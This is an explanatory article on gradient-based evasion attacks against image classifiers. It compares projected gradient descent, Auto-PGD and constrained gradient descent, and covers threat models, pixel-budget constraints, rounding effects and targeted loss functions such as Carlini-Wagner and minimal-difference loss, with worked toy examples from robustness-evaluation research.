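# Constrained gradient descent as an evasion attack on neural networks

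## What must an evasion attack achieve, and what limits it?

An evasion attack changes an input to a trained machine-learning model so that the model misclassifies it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. With images, the change can be too small for a person to notice, yet a network that labels the original correctly gives the altered copy a different label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and co-authors with first pointing this out for image classifiers.

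Security is the obvious reason to study such attacks, since a spammer wants a filter to pass a message and a malware author wants a detector to pass a file. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason, which applies even when there is no attacker. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so they are very unlikely to distinguish it from a system that never fails. A deliberate search may find the failure.

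Most strong attacks on neural networks follow gradients, and they must keep the change to the input small. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method, takes a step and then clips the result to a fixed limit. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) proposes an alternative of the same name (CGD). CGD includes the limit in the quantity it minimises, so the search can go outside the limit but is pushed back over time. Lin and colleagues report more successful attacks in less time. It is less clear how much of that gain comes from the new treatment of the limit, and working that out requires a precise definition of the limit.

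### A classifier and its gradient

An image classifier takes in pixel values, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives each class a raw score, called a logit. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into numbers that sum to 1 and serve as probabilities, without changing which class scores highest.

Suppose an image has four grey pixels, stored as 153, 102, 128 and 77 on a scale from 0 to 255. A classifier gives "cat" a logit of 2.0 and "dog" a logit of 1.8, so it predicts cat by a margin of 0.2. The input gradient has one number per pixel, the rate at which some chosen quantity changes as that pixel gets brighter. Let the quantity be dog's logit minus cat's, and let the gradient be (4, −3, 2, −1). Brightening the first pixel then favours dog, and brightening the second favours cat. An attacker changes every pixel by 8/255 of the full range, about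 3%, brightening those with a positive gradient and darkening those with a negative one. This raises dog's logit relative to cat's by (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) × 8/255 ≈ 0.31, which exceeds the 0.2 margin, so the prediction becomes dog.

A real image has far more values (3,072 in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes), so thousands of tiny changes can add up in the same way. The toy example's gradient is the same everywhere, but a real network's gradient changes as the input changes, so attacks usually take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one.

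### What the attacker knows, wants and may do

A claim that a model resists attack means little without a threat model, which Carlini and colleagues describe as a set of assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, goals and capabilities.

PGD and CGD both assume white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the architecture and every weight and can therefore compute the gradient exactly. This assumption deliberately favours the attacker, because a model that withstands white-box attacks also withstands an attacker who can only send it inputs and read the outputs, but the converse does not hold. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) similarly explains that white-box testing is popular because the strongest attacks give the most accurate measure of a defence.

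An untargeted attack on the cat picture succeeds if the network gives it any label other than cat. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, say dog, and the attack fails if the network labels the picture frog. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so targeted attacks are in theory harder. Lin and colleagues mainly study targeted attacks.

The attacker has a budget, ε, which is the largest perturbation allowed under a stated distance. The usual distance for images, and the most important here, is ℓ∞, which measures the largest change to any single input value and does not limit how many values change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defences, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes. These limits are meant to be small enough that no allowed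 change alters what the picture shows. Carlini and colleagues note that noise of 0.2 (51/255) makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, and that at 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into solid grey, so no classifier can beat guessing. They concede that a limit of this kind matches real threats poorly, but argue that a model which fails under so narrow a limit will almost certainly fail under realistic ones.

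The success rate of an attack is the share of original inputs for which it achieves the desired outcome within the budget. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an evaluator has tried the chosen attacks. For an untargeted attack, the two sum to 1 (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024, *AttackBench*). At ε = 0, robust accuracy is ordinary accuracy. The two need not sum to 1 for a targeted attack, because the model can be wrong even when the attack fails. For example, an attack meant to make the model classify an image as a dog may instead make it misclassify the image as a frog.

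Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. The measured figure can be too high because an attack may miss a perturbation that causes an error. Croce and colleagues point out that computing the true figure is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for single-layer networks under the common distance limits.

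Lin and colleagues test their attack on networks that have been through adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and adds them to the data with their correct labels. They describe it as one of the strongest defences, but its protection is far from complete. Among the CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) compares, ordinary accuracy ranges from 82% to 94%, and robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 ranges from 27% to 64%.

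### Which images count

A hard constraint is a condition that the final input must meet exactly for the attack to count, and an input is feasible if it meets every one of them. Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one and i for any single value in it. Then, for every i:

- |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε (the budget)
- 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 (the range of brightness)
- 255 · x′ᵢ is a whole number (the 8-bit grid)

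The budget and the brightness range together keep each value between max(xᵢ − ε, 0) and min(xᵢ + ε, 1). The grid condition applies because the file format stores each value as one of 256 levels.

At ε = 8/255, a value can change by up to eight levels in either direction, so it has at most 17 possible levels. The toy image's first pixel, at 153, can take any level from 145 to 161. A black pixel can only increase, so it has nine possible levels. The feasible set is therefore finite, but for a CIFAR-10 image it is too large to search exhaustively. Four pixels allow up to 17⁴ = 83,521 images, and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image allow up to 17³⁰⁷², a number with 3,780 digits.

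Gradient methods treat pixel values as continuous and leave rounding until the image is saved, which can undo the attack. In the toy example, dog overtakes cat once every pixel has moved by slightly more than 5.1 levels. If the attack stops at 5.2, the image is adversarial, but saving it rounds each change to 5 levels. Dog's gain then drops to 10 × 5/255 ≈ 0.196, and the prediction reverts to cat. Rounding would have changed nothing if the attack had continued to 6 levels or used the whole budget of 8.

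Bu, Duan and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019). They ran 20 published tools with default settings and compared success before and after converting the results to whole-number pixels. Fourteen of the tools lost some success, and eight lost more than half. On ImageNet pictures, the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack fell from 100% to 10%, and that of DeepFool, another attack that looks for very small changes, fell from 100% to 23%. The basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD that moves in whole pixel levels, lost no success. Bu and colleagues warn that the tools differ in models and settings, so the figures do not rank the attacks against one another, but the pattern fits the toy example. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) also finds that rounding hurts attacks that stop just across the border between two classes and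 makes almost no difference when the distortion is large.

Carlini and Wagner round each pixel to the nearest level and, if the attack then fails, change one pixel at a time until it works again. They report that this search never failed, and they count successes only after rounding. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient of the loss to decide which way to round each pixel.

Lin and colleagues deal with the problem during the search. At every iteration they copy the current image, round the copy to the 8-bit grid, clip it to the budget and the brightness range, and classify it. If the copy gets the target label, the attack stops and counts as a success; otherwise the search continues from the unrounded image. They also choose budgets that are whole multiples of 1/255. A budget of 0.3, by contrast, corresponds to 76.5 levels, so a pixel pushed to the limit lands between two storable values. Bu and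 colleagues saw a small gap of this sort with the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, and it disappeared when they set ε to 76/255.

Not all definitions include the grid condition. Croce and colleagues define the permitted perturbations as a continuous region, so an attack that succeeds under their definition may not survive being saved as an ordinary image file. Success rates under the two definitions therefore measure slightly different things, though at 8/255 the difference is probably small for attacks that use most of the budget.

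### Two ways to state the problem

Researchers pose the attacker's task in two forms. A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for any misclassified image within it:

find x′ such that the prediction for x′ is wrong, D(x′, x) ≤ ε and x′ is a valid image.

Here D is the chosen distance. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification:

minimise D(x′, x) such that the prediction for x′ is wrong and x′ is a valid image.

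In the targeted versions, "is wrong" becomes "is the target class". Neither condition gives a gradient method a slope to follow, because the predicted label jumps directly from cat to dog, so attacks use a smoother loss instead. PGD and CGD are fixed-budget attacks, while Carlini and Wagner's are minimum-norm attacks.

Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) observe in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* that solving the minimum-norm problem is equivalent to solving the fixed-budget problem for every ε. In the toy example, the smallest change on the grid that turns the cat into a dog is 6/255, so an attack exists only at budgets of 6/255 or more. Carlini and colleagues note that one can sort the images in a test set by their minimum distances and read off accuracy at any budget. A fixed-budget attack covers only one value of ε, so plotting accuracy against ε takes a new run for each value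 or a binary search on each image.

Rony and colleagues call the minimum-norm problem more general but more difficult. The equivalence holds only for exact solutions, and real attacks find approximate ones. An adversarial example at distance 7/255 proves that the model fails at 7/255 and above, but a better search might have found one at 6/255.

### Two meanings of adding a constraint

The name "constrained gradient descent" invites a misreading, because adding a constraint to an attack can mean two quite different things.

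An attack may also have to satisfy a new condition on which inputs are valid. Suppose the first pixel of the toy image has to keep its original value. The other three can shift the balance by at most (3 + 2 + 1) × 8/255 ≈ 0.19, which is less than the 0.2 needed, so no feasible image gets the label dog any more. Validity rules for other kinds of data, such as one field having to equal the sum of two others, work the same way. A new condition only removes inputs from the feasible set, so it can remove adversarial examples but never create any.

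Any perturbation allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so an attack's success rate should never fall as ε grows. Carlini and colleagues conclude that if it does, the attack is probably flawed.

Adding a constraint can also mean building into the search a condition that already applies. This doesn't change the feasible set, but it may change how many of the set's adversarial examples the search finds.

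Carlini and Wagner ran an experiment of this second sort on the brightness range, enforcing it in three ways that all allow the same set of images. They clipped the image after every step, clipped it inside the function being minimised, or rewrote each pixel as ½(tanh w + 1), which stays between 0 and 1 for any w. On handwritten digits with randomly chosen targets, and with a loss built from differences between softmax probabilities, the success rates were 74%, 63% and 44% respectively, although the additional successes came with much larger changes to the image. With a better loss, built from logits, all three versions succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 sizes of the perturbations were 3.41, 4.11 and 3.47. So the way an attack enforces a constraint can matter a good deal or rather little, depending on the loss. Plain clipping did fairly well in both cases. The experiment concerns the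 brightness range in a minimum-norm attack, though, and clipping to a tight ε may behave differently.

CGD adds a constraint only in this second sense. PGD also obeys the budget, because it clips after every step to keep its candidates within ε of the original. The same adversarial examples are therefore available to both attacks, so if CGD finds more of them, the cause must be how it searches. Lin and colleagues blame PGD's clipping, which its loss doesn't take into account, so the gradient may keep pushing towards changes that the next clip removes.

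## How does projected gradient descent stay within the budget, and what does projection cost?

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) did much to establish PGD, using it to test networks and to generate examples for adversarial training.

In a targeted attack, the loss L is a number that falls as the network moves towards the target label. One iteration is then

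x′ ← clip(x′ − α · sign(∂L/∂x′)).

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0 if the entry is 0), and α is the step size, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly α, regardless of the gradient's size. This suits an ℓ∞ budget because, if no value may move by more than α, moving all of them by the full α lowers the loss fastest, at least while the gradient stays roughly constant. An untargeted attack reverses the sign of the update to raise the loss for the correct label.

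The clip returns any value that has left its permitted range to the nearest end of that range. Projection means moving a point to the nearest feasible point, and here that is the same as clipping, because each value has its own limits and the nearest point can be found one value at a time. (The 8-bit grid is left for later.)

### One pixel, step by step

The first pixel of the toy image has the stored value 153, which is 0.6 on the scale from 0 to 1. At ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.0314, it can take any value from 0.5686 to 0.6314. Lin and colleagues give PGD's default settings as a step size of 0.01 and 40 iterations. Suppose the gradient keeps favouring a brighter pixel:

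| Step | Before the clip | After the clip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6100 | 0.6100 |
| 2 | 0.6200 | 0.6200 |
| 3 | 0.6300 | 0.6300 |
| 4 | 0.6400 | 0.6314 |
| 5 | 0.6414 | 0.6314 |

The clip cuts the fourth step short, so the pixel gains 0.0014 instead of 0.01. If the gradient's sign never changes, the remaining 36 of the 40 iterations leave this pixel at its limit, though they may still move other pixels. If the sign changes, the next step takes the pixel off the limit, down to 0.6214.

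PGD can settle on an image that no small change improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere in the permitted region. To investigate this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, although the end points were far apart. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better solutions than PGD. If they are right, handling the budget differently would improve the attack very little.

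### How Auto-PGD chooses its steps

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that there was something to gain from the step size. With a fixed step, the loss levels off after a few iterations and further ones add little. Their Auto-PGD starts with very long steps and shortens them when progress stalls, so the user only has to choose the number of iterations. Each iteration has two parts:

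z = clip(x′ − α · sign(∂L/∂x′))

new x′ = clip(x′ + 0.75 · (z − x′) + 0.25 · (x′ − previous x′))

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second takes three-quarters of that step, adds a quarter of the previous move (the momentum term) and clips the result again.

The initial step size is 2ε, the full width of the budget, so at first every pixel in z is at one of its two limits. Suppose ε is 8 levels and a pixel's offset from its original value has just changed from 0 to +8. If the gradient then changes sign, plain PGD with the same step size would move the offset to −8, while Auto-PGD moves it to 8 − 0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 8 = −2. If the gradient keeps its sign, momentum raises the offset to +10 and the second clip returns it to +8. Auto-PGD therefore relies on clipping more than PGD does, at least early in a run.

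At set checkpoints the algorithm considers halving the step size. By Croce and Hein's formula, these fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a run of 100. It halves the step if either of these holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint improved the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the search restarts from the best image so far. It explores the permitted region with long steps early on, then refines the result with shorter ones.

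Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 to 37 models, depending on the loss. It lowered average robust accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points more than the version of PGD that most often did best. So PGD plateaued slightly short of the best that gradients could do. But *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports that Auto-PGD often does no better than PGD with a fixed step, and sometimes does worse.

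### Can clipping undo progress?

Auto-PGD's loss, like PGD's, does not account for the clipping that follows. Lin and colleagues warn that the images within the budget that fool the network may lie in directions other than the gradient's, and that projecting back into the permitted region may make misclassification less likely.

The two complaints are that clipping wastes steps and that it undoes progress. The pixel above, with its 36 idle iterations, shows that clipping can waste steps. Determining whether it can also undo progress takes a little algebra.

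Start from a feasible image and write gᵢ for the gradient at value i. A sign step proposes to move that value by −α · sign(gᵢ). If this crosses a limit, the clip returns the value to the limit, which lies somewhere between its starting point and the proposed one (or at the starting point itself). The actual move is therefore

dᵢ = −cᵢ · sign(gᵢ), where 0 ≤ cᵢ ≤ α.

Clipping can shorten a move or cancel it, but it can't reverse it. To first order, meaning for steps short enough that the gradient barely changes, the change in the loss is the sum of each gradient times each move:

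Σ gᵢdᵢ = −Σ cᵢ|gᵢ| ≤ 0.

No term in the sum is positive, so to first order a clipped sign step never raises the loss. It may lower the loss by less than the unclipped step would, but the unclipped step would take the image outside the budget.

The sum is zero only when every value with a nonzero gradient is already at the limit the step pushes it against. In that case, no small feasible change would lower the loss to first order. There may be a successful image elsewhere in the permitted region, as Lin and colleagues suggest, but the gradient at this point doesn't show where. In the toy example, where the gradient is constant, PGD ends with changes of +8, −8, +8 and −8 levels, which give the best feasible image. The only drawback of clipping there is that some steps leave the image unchanged.

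A more general result covers any convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Let P be the projection onto the region, d the direction of the step and x⁺ = P(x′ − αd) the new image. Define G = (x′ − x⁺)/α, which equals d when the projection has no effect. Then

d · G ≥ ‖G‖².

Because x⁺ is the feasible point nearest to the unprojected point x′ − αd, the line from x⁺ to x′ − αd meets the line from x⁺ to any other feasible point at 90° or more. Since x′ is feasible, (x′ − αd − x⁺) · (x′ − x⁺) ≤ 0, and substituting αG for x′ − x⁺ gives the inequality.

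If d is the gradient itself, the loss changes to first order by −α d · G, which is at most −α‖G‖², so any projected step that moves the image lowers the loss. For a sign step, d is not the gradient, so the inequality does not directly bound the change in loss. The value-by-value argument is needed instead, and it requires each value to have its own limits. An ℓ2 budget limits the overall length of the perturbation, so projection shrinks all the changes together, and a sign step followed by projection can raise the loss even to first order.

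### What the argument leaves open

Real steps have a finite length, and real losses curve. Suppose the loss depends on the next moves of two pixels, m₁ and m₂, measured in levels, as

L = −m₁ − m₂ + (m₁ − m₂)².

At the starting point, a small brightening of either pixel lowers the loss. A PGD step of 0.01 is 2.55 levels, and if both pixels move by that much, the loss falls by 5.1. But if the first pixel is already at its upper limit, clipping holds it there while the second moves, and the loss rises by 3.95 (−2.55 + 6.50). A step of half a level would still lower the loss, by 0.25, which is consistent with the first-order argument.

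Lin and colleagues are right that projection can work against the attack. How often it does so has to be measured. A rising loss doesn't prove that projection is the cause, because a long step on a curved loss can overshoot even without clipping.

With fixed steps, PGD can also cycle through the same images. In a two-dimensional example from Doldo and colleagues, the nearest adversarial image lies just outside the budget, and PGD alternates between two points on the edge, one on either side of it. Because PGD's next step depends only on the current image, a run that returns exactly to an earlier image repeats forever. Doldo and colleagues use this to stop such runs early, which saves up to 96% of the computation without changing the result.

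In one of their measurements, PGD on a CIFAR-10 model fell into a cycle of length two, and the cosine similarity between successive signed gradients settled near 0.7. Since all the entries were nonzero, this means that about 85% of the signs stayed the same from one step to the next and about 15%, or some 460 of 3,072, flipped. A value pushed in the same direction at every step can only be part of a cycle if it is stuck at its limit, so clipping must have cancelled about 85% of the moves at every step.

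A run of PGD that enters a cycle may not have missed anything, because Doldo and colleagues associate cycles with images that have no adversarial example within the budget. However, a cycle proves only that this run will not succeed, not that no such example exists.

Momentum might also move a value against its current gradient. With Auto-PGD's weights, this can only happen just after a restart. While the step size α stays the same, no move is longer than α. If a value's last move went against its current gradient step, that step points back toward the value's previous position, which was feasible, so the value has room to move back at least that far. The clipped gradient step is then at least as long as the last move, and it has three times the weight. After a restart, however, the "last move" is the jump back to the best image, which may be several times longer than the new step.

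A series of downhill steps may fail to reach an adversarial image even if one exists. The permitted region is a box, so a straight line inside it joins any two feasible images, but the loss along that line can block the search. Mądry and colleagues used an untargeted attack, which maximises the loss, and found that the loss dropped in the middle of the line between two good solutions. A search that stays near one solution may therefore never reach a better one. A search that can leave the box might find a way round, but it might also spend its time on images that aren't permitted.

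*Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) presents one way to search outside the budget without a penalty like CGD's. Its method, Raw Gradient Descent, drops the sign function and updates an unclipped hidden copy of the perturbation. According to the paper, raw gradients work badly when each update starts from the clipped perturbation, because clipping removes much of the information about their size.

The hidden copy also makes a pixel slower to reverse direction. Suppose ten steps of 2.55 levels have pushed a pixel upwards. Under PGD the pixel is at +8, and one step back moves it. The hidden copy is at +25.5, so the clipped pixel doesn't move until the seventh step back. This delay could help if the early gradients were right and the later ones noisy, but it could hurt if the early ones were misleading.

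### How often does projection get in the way?

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) comes close to measuring this, although its attack is unusual. In test-time adaptation, a deployed model keeps adjusting itself to the unlabelled inputs it receives. The attacker submits slightly altered images so that, after adapting to the batch, the model assigns the attacker's chosen label to other users' images that carry a particular trigger. The attack clips its perturbations to an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 after every update.

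To check the effect of projection, Nguyen and Nguyen ran a second version that discarded any projected update that failed to lower the attack loss. Across five adaptation methods, it discarded only 3.18% to 3.41% of updates. The success rate, originally between 89.6% and 95.9%, fell by 0.18 to 0.38 percentage points.

The 3% figure is best read as a ceiling on the share of updates that projection spoiled in this setting. Nguyen and Nguyen give no matching count for unprojected updates, some of which would probably have failed too. Their step direction also mixes the gradient of the attack loss with that of a second loss meant to keep the attack inconspicuous, and the two gradients conflicted in 99.9% of iterations. They show that a projected update is sure to lower the attack loss if

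(1 − Mα/2) · ‖G‖ > ‖d − g‖,

where g is the gradient of the attack loss and M limits how fast that gradient can change. With no second loss, d equals g and the right-hand side is zero, so any step that moves the image works as long as α is below 2/M. Mixing in the second loss makes the condition harder to meet, whatever projection does.

The result may not carry over to PGD on an ordinary classifier, because these updates use the size of the gradient as well as its sign. It also doesn't cover routes outside the budget. An attack could lower its loss at nearly every step and still end up in the wrong part of the permitted region.

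Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded PGD's progress in a simpler setting. He trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, in three ways: normally, with adversarial training at ε = 0.1, and with adversarial training at ε = 0.2. He then ran 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified images per model, with one random start per image and a step size of ε/4.

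In the runs Durgule reports in detail, at ε = 0.1, the average loss rose at first and then levelled off before the last step. The attack was untargeted, so a rising loss is progress. Clipping alone could produce this pattern, since a pixel that gets the same push at every step reaches its limit within eight steps from any starting point. But the loss would also level off at a local optimum. Durgule doesn't report how many pixels were at their limits or include a run without projection, so we can't tell from his curves which explanation is right.

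His figures on gradient direction are more relevant to the first-order argument, which assumes a constant gradient. At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 for the model trained at ε = 0.1 but only 0.198 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. In the second model, a single step of 0.025 typically turned the gradient by nearly a right angle. The argument is therefore unreliable for a step that long, although the alignment improved later in the run. PGD's default step of 0.01 is shorter, and his network and dataset are very simple, so the gradient may turn less in other settings.

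Durgule's main conclusion is that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness. The two adversarially trained models had similar curves, with final losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 were 8.4% and 68.2%. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the robust accuracies were 73.0% and 75.3%, so similar curves would be expected.

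An attack can also improve on Auto-PGD without changing the projection. In *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022) kept the clip and Auto-PGD's rule for shortening steps, but replaced the gradient with a direction that combines it with earlier search directions, and dropped the separate momentum term. With the same loss, number of iterations and five restarts for each attack, theirs had the higher success rate on 63 of 64 models. The margins were modest. On 17 models for CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes, the difference ranged from −0.2 to +1.0 percentage points. These results are still a reason for caution about CGD, because they show that an attack can beat Auto-PGD by about a point without enforcing the budget differently.

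## Which loss should a targeted attack minimise?

Changing the loss can improve an attack even if the way it enforces the budget stays the same. This makes CGD harder to judge, because Lin and colleagues introduced a new loss, called minimal difference (MD) loss, along with their new treatment of the budget. They also tested MD loss in ordinary Auto-PGD, which on average found more targeted adversarial examples with it than with any of three established losses.

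### Four losses and one example

Write Zᵢ for the logit of class i, pᵢ for its softmax probability, t for the target class and y for the correct class. A rival is any class other than the target. In the form that a targeted attack minimises, the four losses are:

- Cross-entropy: −log pₜ, which equals −Zₜ + log Σ exp(Zᵢ)
- Carlini-Wagner: the highest rival's logit minus Zₜ
- Difference of logits ratio (DLR): (Z_y − Zₜ) / (Z₍₁₎ − ½Z₍₃₎ − ½Z₍₄₎), where Z₍ₖ₎ is the kth-highest logit
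- MD: Σ max(Zᵢ + δ − Zₜ, 0), where δ is 10⁻¹⁵

Suppose that partway through an attack, a picture of a cat has logits of 3.0 for cat, 2.9 for frog, 2.0 for dog (the target) and 1.0 for ship. The table gives each loss and the rate at which it changes with each logit. Minimising a loss pushes logits with a positive rate down and those with a negative rate up.

| Loss | Value | Cat (3.0) | Frog (2.9) | Dog (2.0) | Ship (1.0) |
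|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.88 | +0.42 | +0.38 | −0.85 | +0.06 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| DLR | 0.67 | +0.22 | 0 | −0.44 | +0.22 |
| MD | 1.9 | +1 | +1 | −2 | 0 |

The Carlini-Wagner loss depends only on the scores of dog, the target, and cat, the top rival, so frog has no effect on it until frog overtakes cat. The MD loss adds up the leads of cat and frog over dog, 1.0 and 0.9, and the attack pushes both down. Ship adds nothing to the loss because it already scores below dog, and lowering it further doesn't help the attacker.

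The tiny δ stops the loss from reaching zero too early when a rival's logit equals the target's. Lin and colleagues chose its size to suit Python's 64-bit numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, which is common for neural networks, adding 10⁻¹⁵ to a logit of 2 changes nothing, but exact ties should be rare enough that this matters little.

Cross-entropy acts on every rival at once. Its gradient with respect to the image is

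Σ pᵢ(∇Zᵢ − ∇Zₜ), summed over the rivals,

so each rival counts in proportion to its probability. *JMA* (2024) points out that only the target's probability appears in the loss, but raising it necessarily lowers the others. The weights sum to 1 − pₜ, so the gradient fades as the target's probability approaches 1. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) treats this as a weakness in attacks meant to transfer to other networks, for which a large lead is useful. An attack that stops at its first success has usually finished before the fading matters.

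The DLR loss compares dog only with the correct class. In the example, its gradient lowers ship, which is no threat, and doesn't change frog. If the attack brings dog to 2.6 and cat to 2.5, the loss is already negative, although frog is still highest at 2.9. Croce and Hein use the targeted version to look for any misclassification, trying nine target classes in turn, so overtaking the correct class is enough for them, but it isn't enough for an attacker who needs a particular label. This may partly explain why Lin and colleagues, running Auto-PGD with the three older losses, found Carlini-Wagner the best on six of seven CIFAR-10 models and on ImageNet. In Croce and Hein's untargeted tests, DLR did slightly better on average, leaving a robust accuracy of 48.5% against 49.5% for Carlini-Wagner and 54.0% for cross-entropy.

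### What rescaling the logits does

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number never changes a prediction, but it can disable an attack. An untargeted attack with cross-entropy raises −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class, and the gradient of that loss approaches zero as p_y approaches 1. Suppose the correct class's logit exceeds every other by at least 1.1. If the developer multiplies all the logits by 100, the gap becomes at least 110 and every other class's probability is at most about 10⁻⁴⁸, which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point. The computed gradient is then also zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

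Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model on which the gradient of the cross-entropy loss was zero for almost every input value. The model's accuracy on unmodified images was 81.3%. Auto-PGD lowered it only to 79.7% with cross-entropy, but to 41.2% with the targeted DLR loss. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD with cross-entropy much more effective. The DLR loss doesn't need this step because rescaling the logits changes its numerator and denominator by the same factor.

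A targeted attack is less prone to this problem because 1 − pₜ is close to 1 at the start. It can still fail if the software calculates the probability and rounds it to zero before taking the logarithm. Carlini and Wagner describe this kind of failure on networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence that raised the average sum of the logits' absolute values from 5.8 to 482. The defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which use logits directly, succeeded every time.

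Rescaling the logits also changes how much each rival class counts in cross-entropy. In the example, cat has a weight of 0.42 and frog 0.38. If the logits are ten times larger, the weights become 0.73 and 0.27, and if they are 100 times larger, cat has practically all the weight. At that scale, cross-entropy gives nearly the same direction as the Carlini-Wagner loss.

The Carlini-Wagner and MD losses both grow in proportion to the logits. This matters when an attack adds the loss to a penalty for leaving the budget, as CGD does, because larger logits give misclassification more weight in the total. Barring extreme values, it makes no difference to PGD, which uses only the gradient's sign.

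### Rivals that take turns

Lin and colleagues noticed a failure that doesn't involve vanishing gradients. In one run of Auto-PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss on CIFAR-10, lowering the score of one non-target class raised the score of another. The two classes kept replacing each other as the prediction over the last 40 iterations, and the target class never ranked first.

A two-pixel version shows how this can go on forever. Cat leads dog by 1.0 and frog leads dog by 0.9. Let the gradient of cat's lead be (−0.5, +0.1) per step and that of frog's lead (+0.1, −0.5), and let ship stay below dog throughout. A sign step against cat brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, which lowers cat's lead by 0.6 and raises frog's by the same amount:

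| Step | Carlini-Wagner: cat's lead, frog's lead | MD: cat's lead, frog's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0, 0.9 | 1.0, 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.4, 1.5 | 0.6, 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4, 1.5 | −0.2, −0.3 |

With the Carlini-Wagner loss, the second step undoes the first. With the MD loss, the two gradients add up to (−0.4, −0.4), so the attack brightens both pixels and dog becomes the top class at the third step. At PGD's default step size, each pixel has by then changed by 7.65 levels, just within a budget of 8.

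The problem comes partly from the sign function. If the attack moved each pixel in proportion to its gradient, a step against cat followed by one against frog would lower both leads, even with the Carlini-Wagner loss. Cross-entropy also avoids the problem in this example. It acts on several rivals at once, as the MD loss does, and takes the same three steps, unless the logits are so large that it acts on one rival at a time.

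The MD loss does not rule out alternation either. Suppose cat is 0.05 above dog and frog is 0.05 below. Frog no longer contributes to the loss, so a step against cat alone puts frog 0.55 above dog, and the next step reverses that change. A larger δ would keep frog in the sum and avoid this, but the loss would stay positive until dog had a clear lead, which is more than the attacker needs.

Carlini and Wagner had encountered a similar problem with their distance penalty. When they penalised only the largest change to any pixel, the search alternated between two pixels with nearly equal changes, reducing one while the other grew. They replaced the maximum with a sum over every change above a threshold, much as the MD loss replaces the highest rival with a sum over all the rivals above the target.

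A sum also has a drawback, which is that it can fall while its largest term rises. It gives a class 0.01 above the target the same weight as one 5 above it. On ImageNet, where hundreds of classes may outrank the target at first, the many classes just above the target could count for more than the highest one. Lin and colleagues still found the MD loss better there, so the benefit seems to outweigh this risk in practice.

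### How often the prediction alternated

To find out how common the problem was, Lin and colleagues attacked 512 CIFAR-10 images with randomly chosen targets. They used two adversarially trained models, one from Ding and co-authors and one from Wong and co-authors, and 320 budgets from 0.1/255 to 32/255. In each run they counted how many times the prediction changed to each class before the attack succeeded or ran out of iterations, and kept the highest count.

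With the Carlini-Wagner loss, the prediction changed to the same class at least ten times at some budget for 226 of the images (44%) on the first model and 265 (52%) on the second. These figures overstate how often this happens in a typical run, since each image had 320 chances to qualify.

Lin and colleagues then compared the two losses with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired measurements to check whether they lean in one direction. They ran one test per budget on each model and lowered the significance threshold to 0.05/320 to correct for the number of tests. The MD loss gave a significantly lower count at 203 of the 320 budgets on the first model and 309 on the second. These included every budget from 0.8/255 to 16.3/255 on the first model and from 0.7/255 to 27.3/255 on the second. Both ranges cover the usual values.

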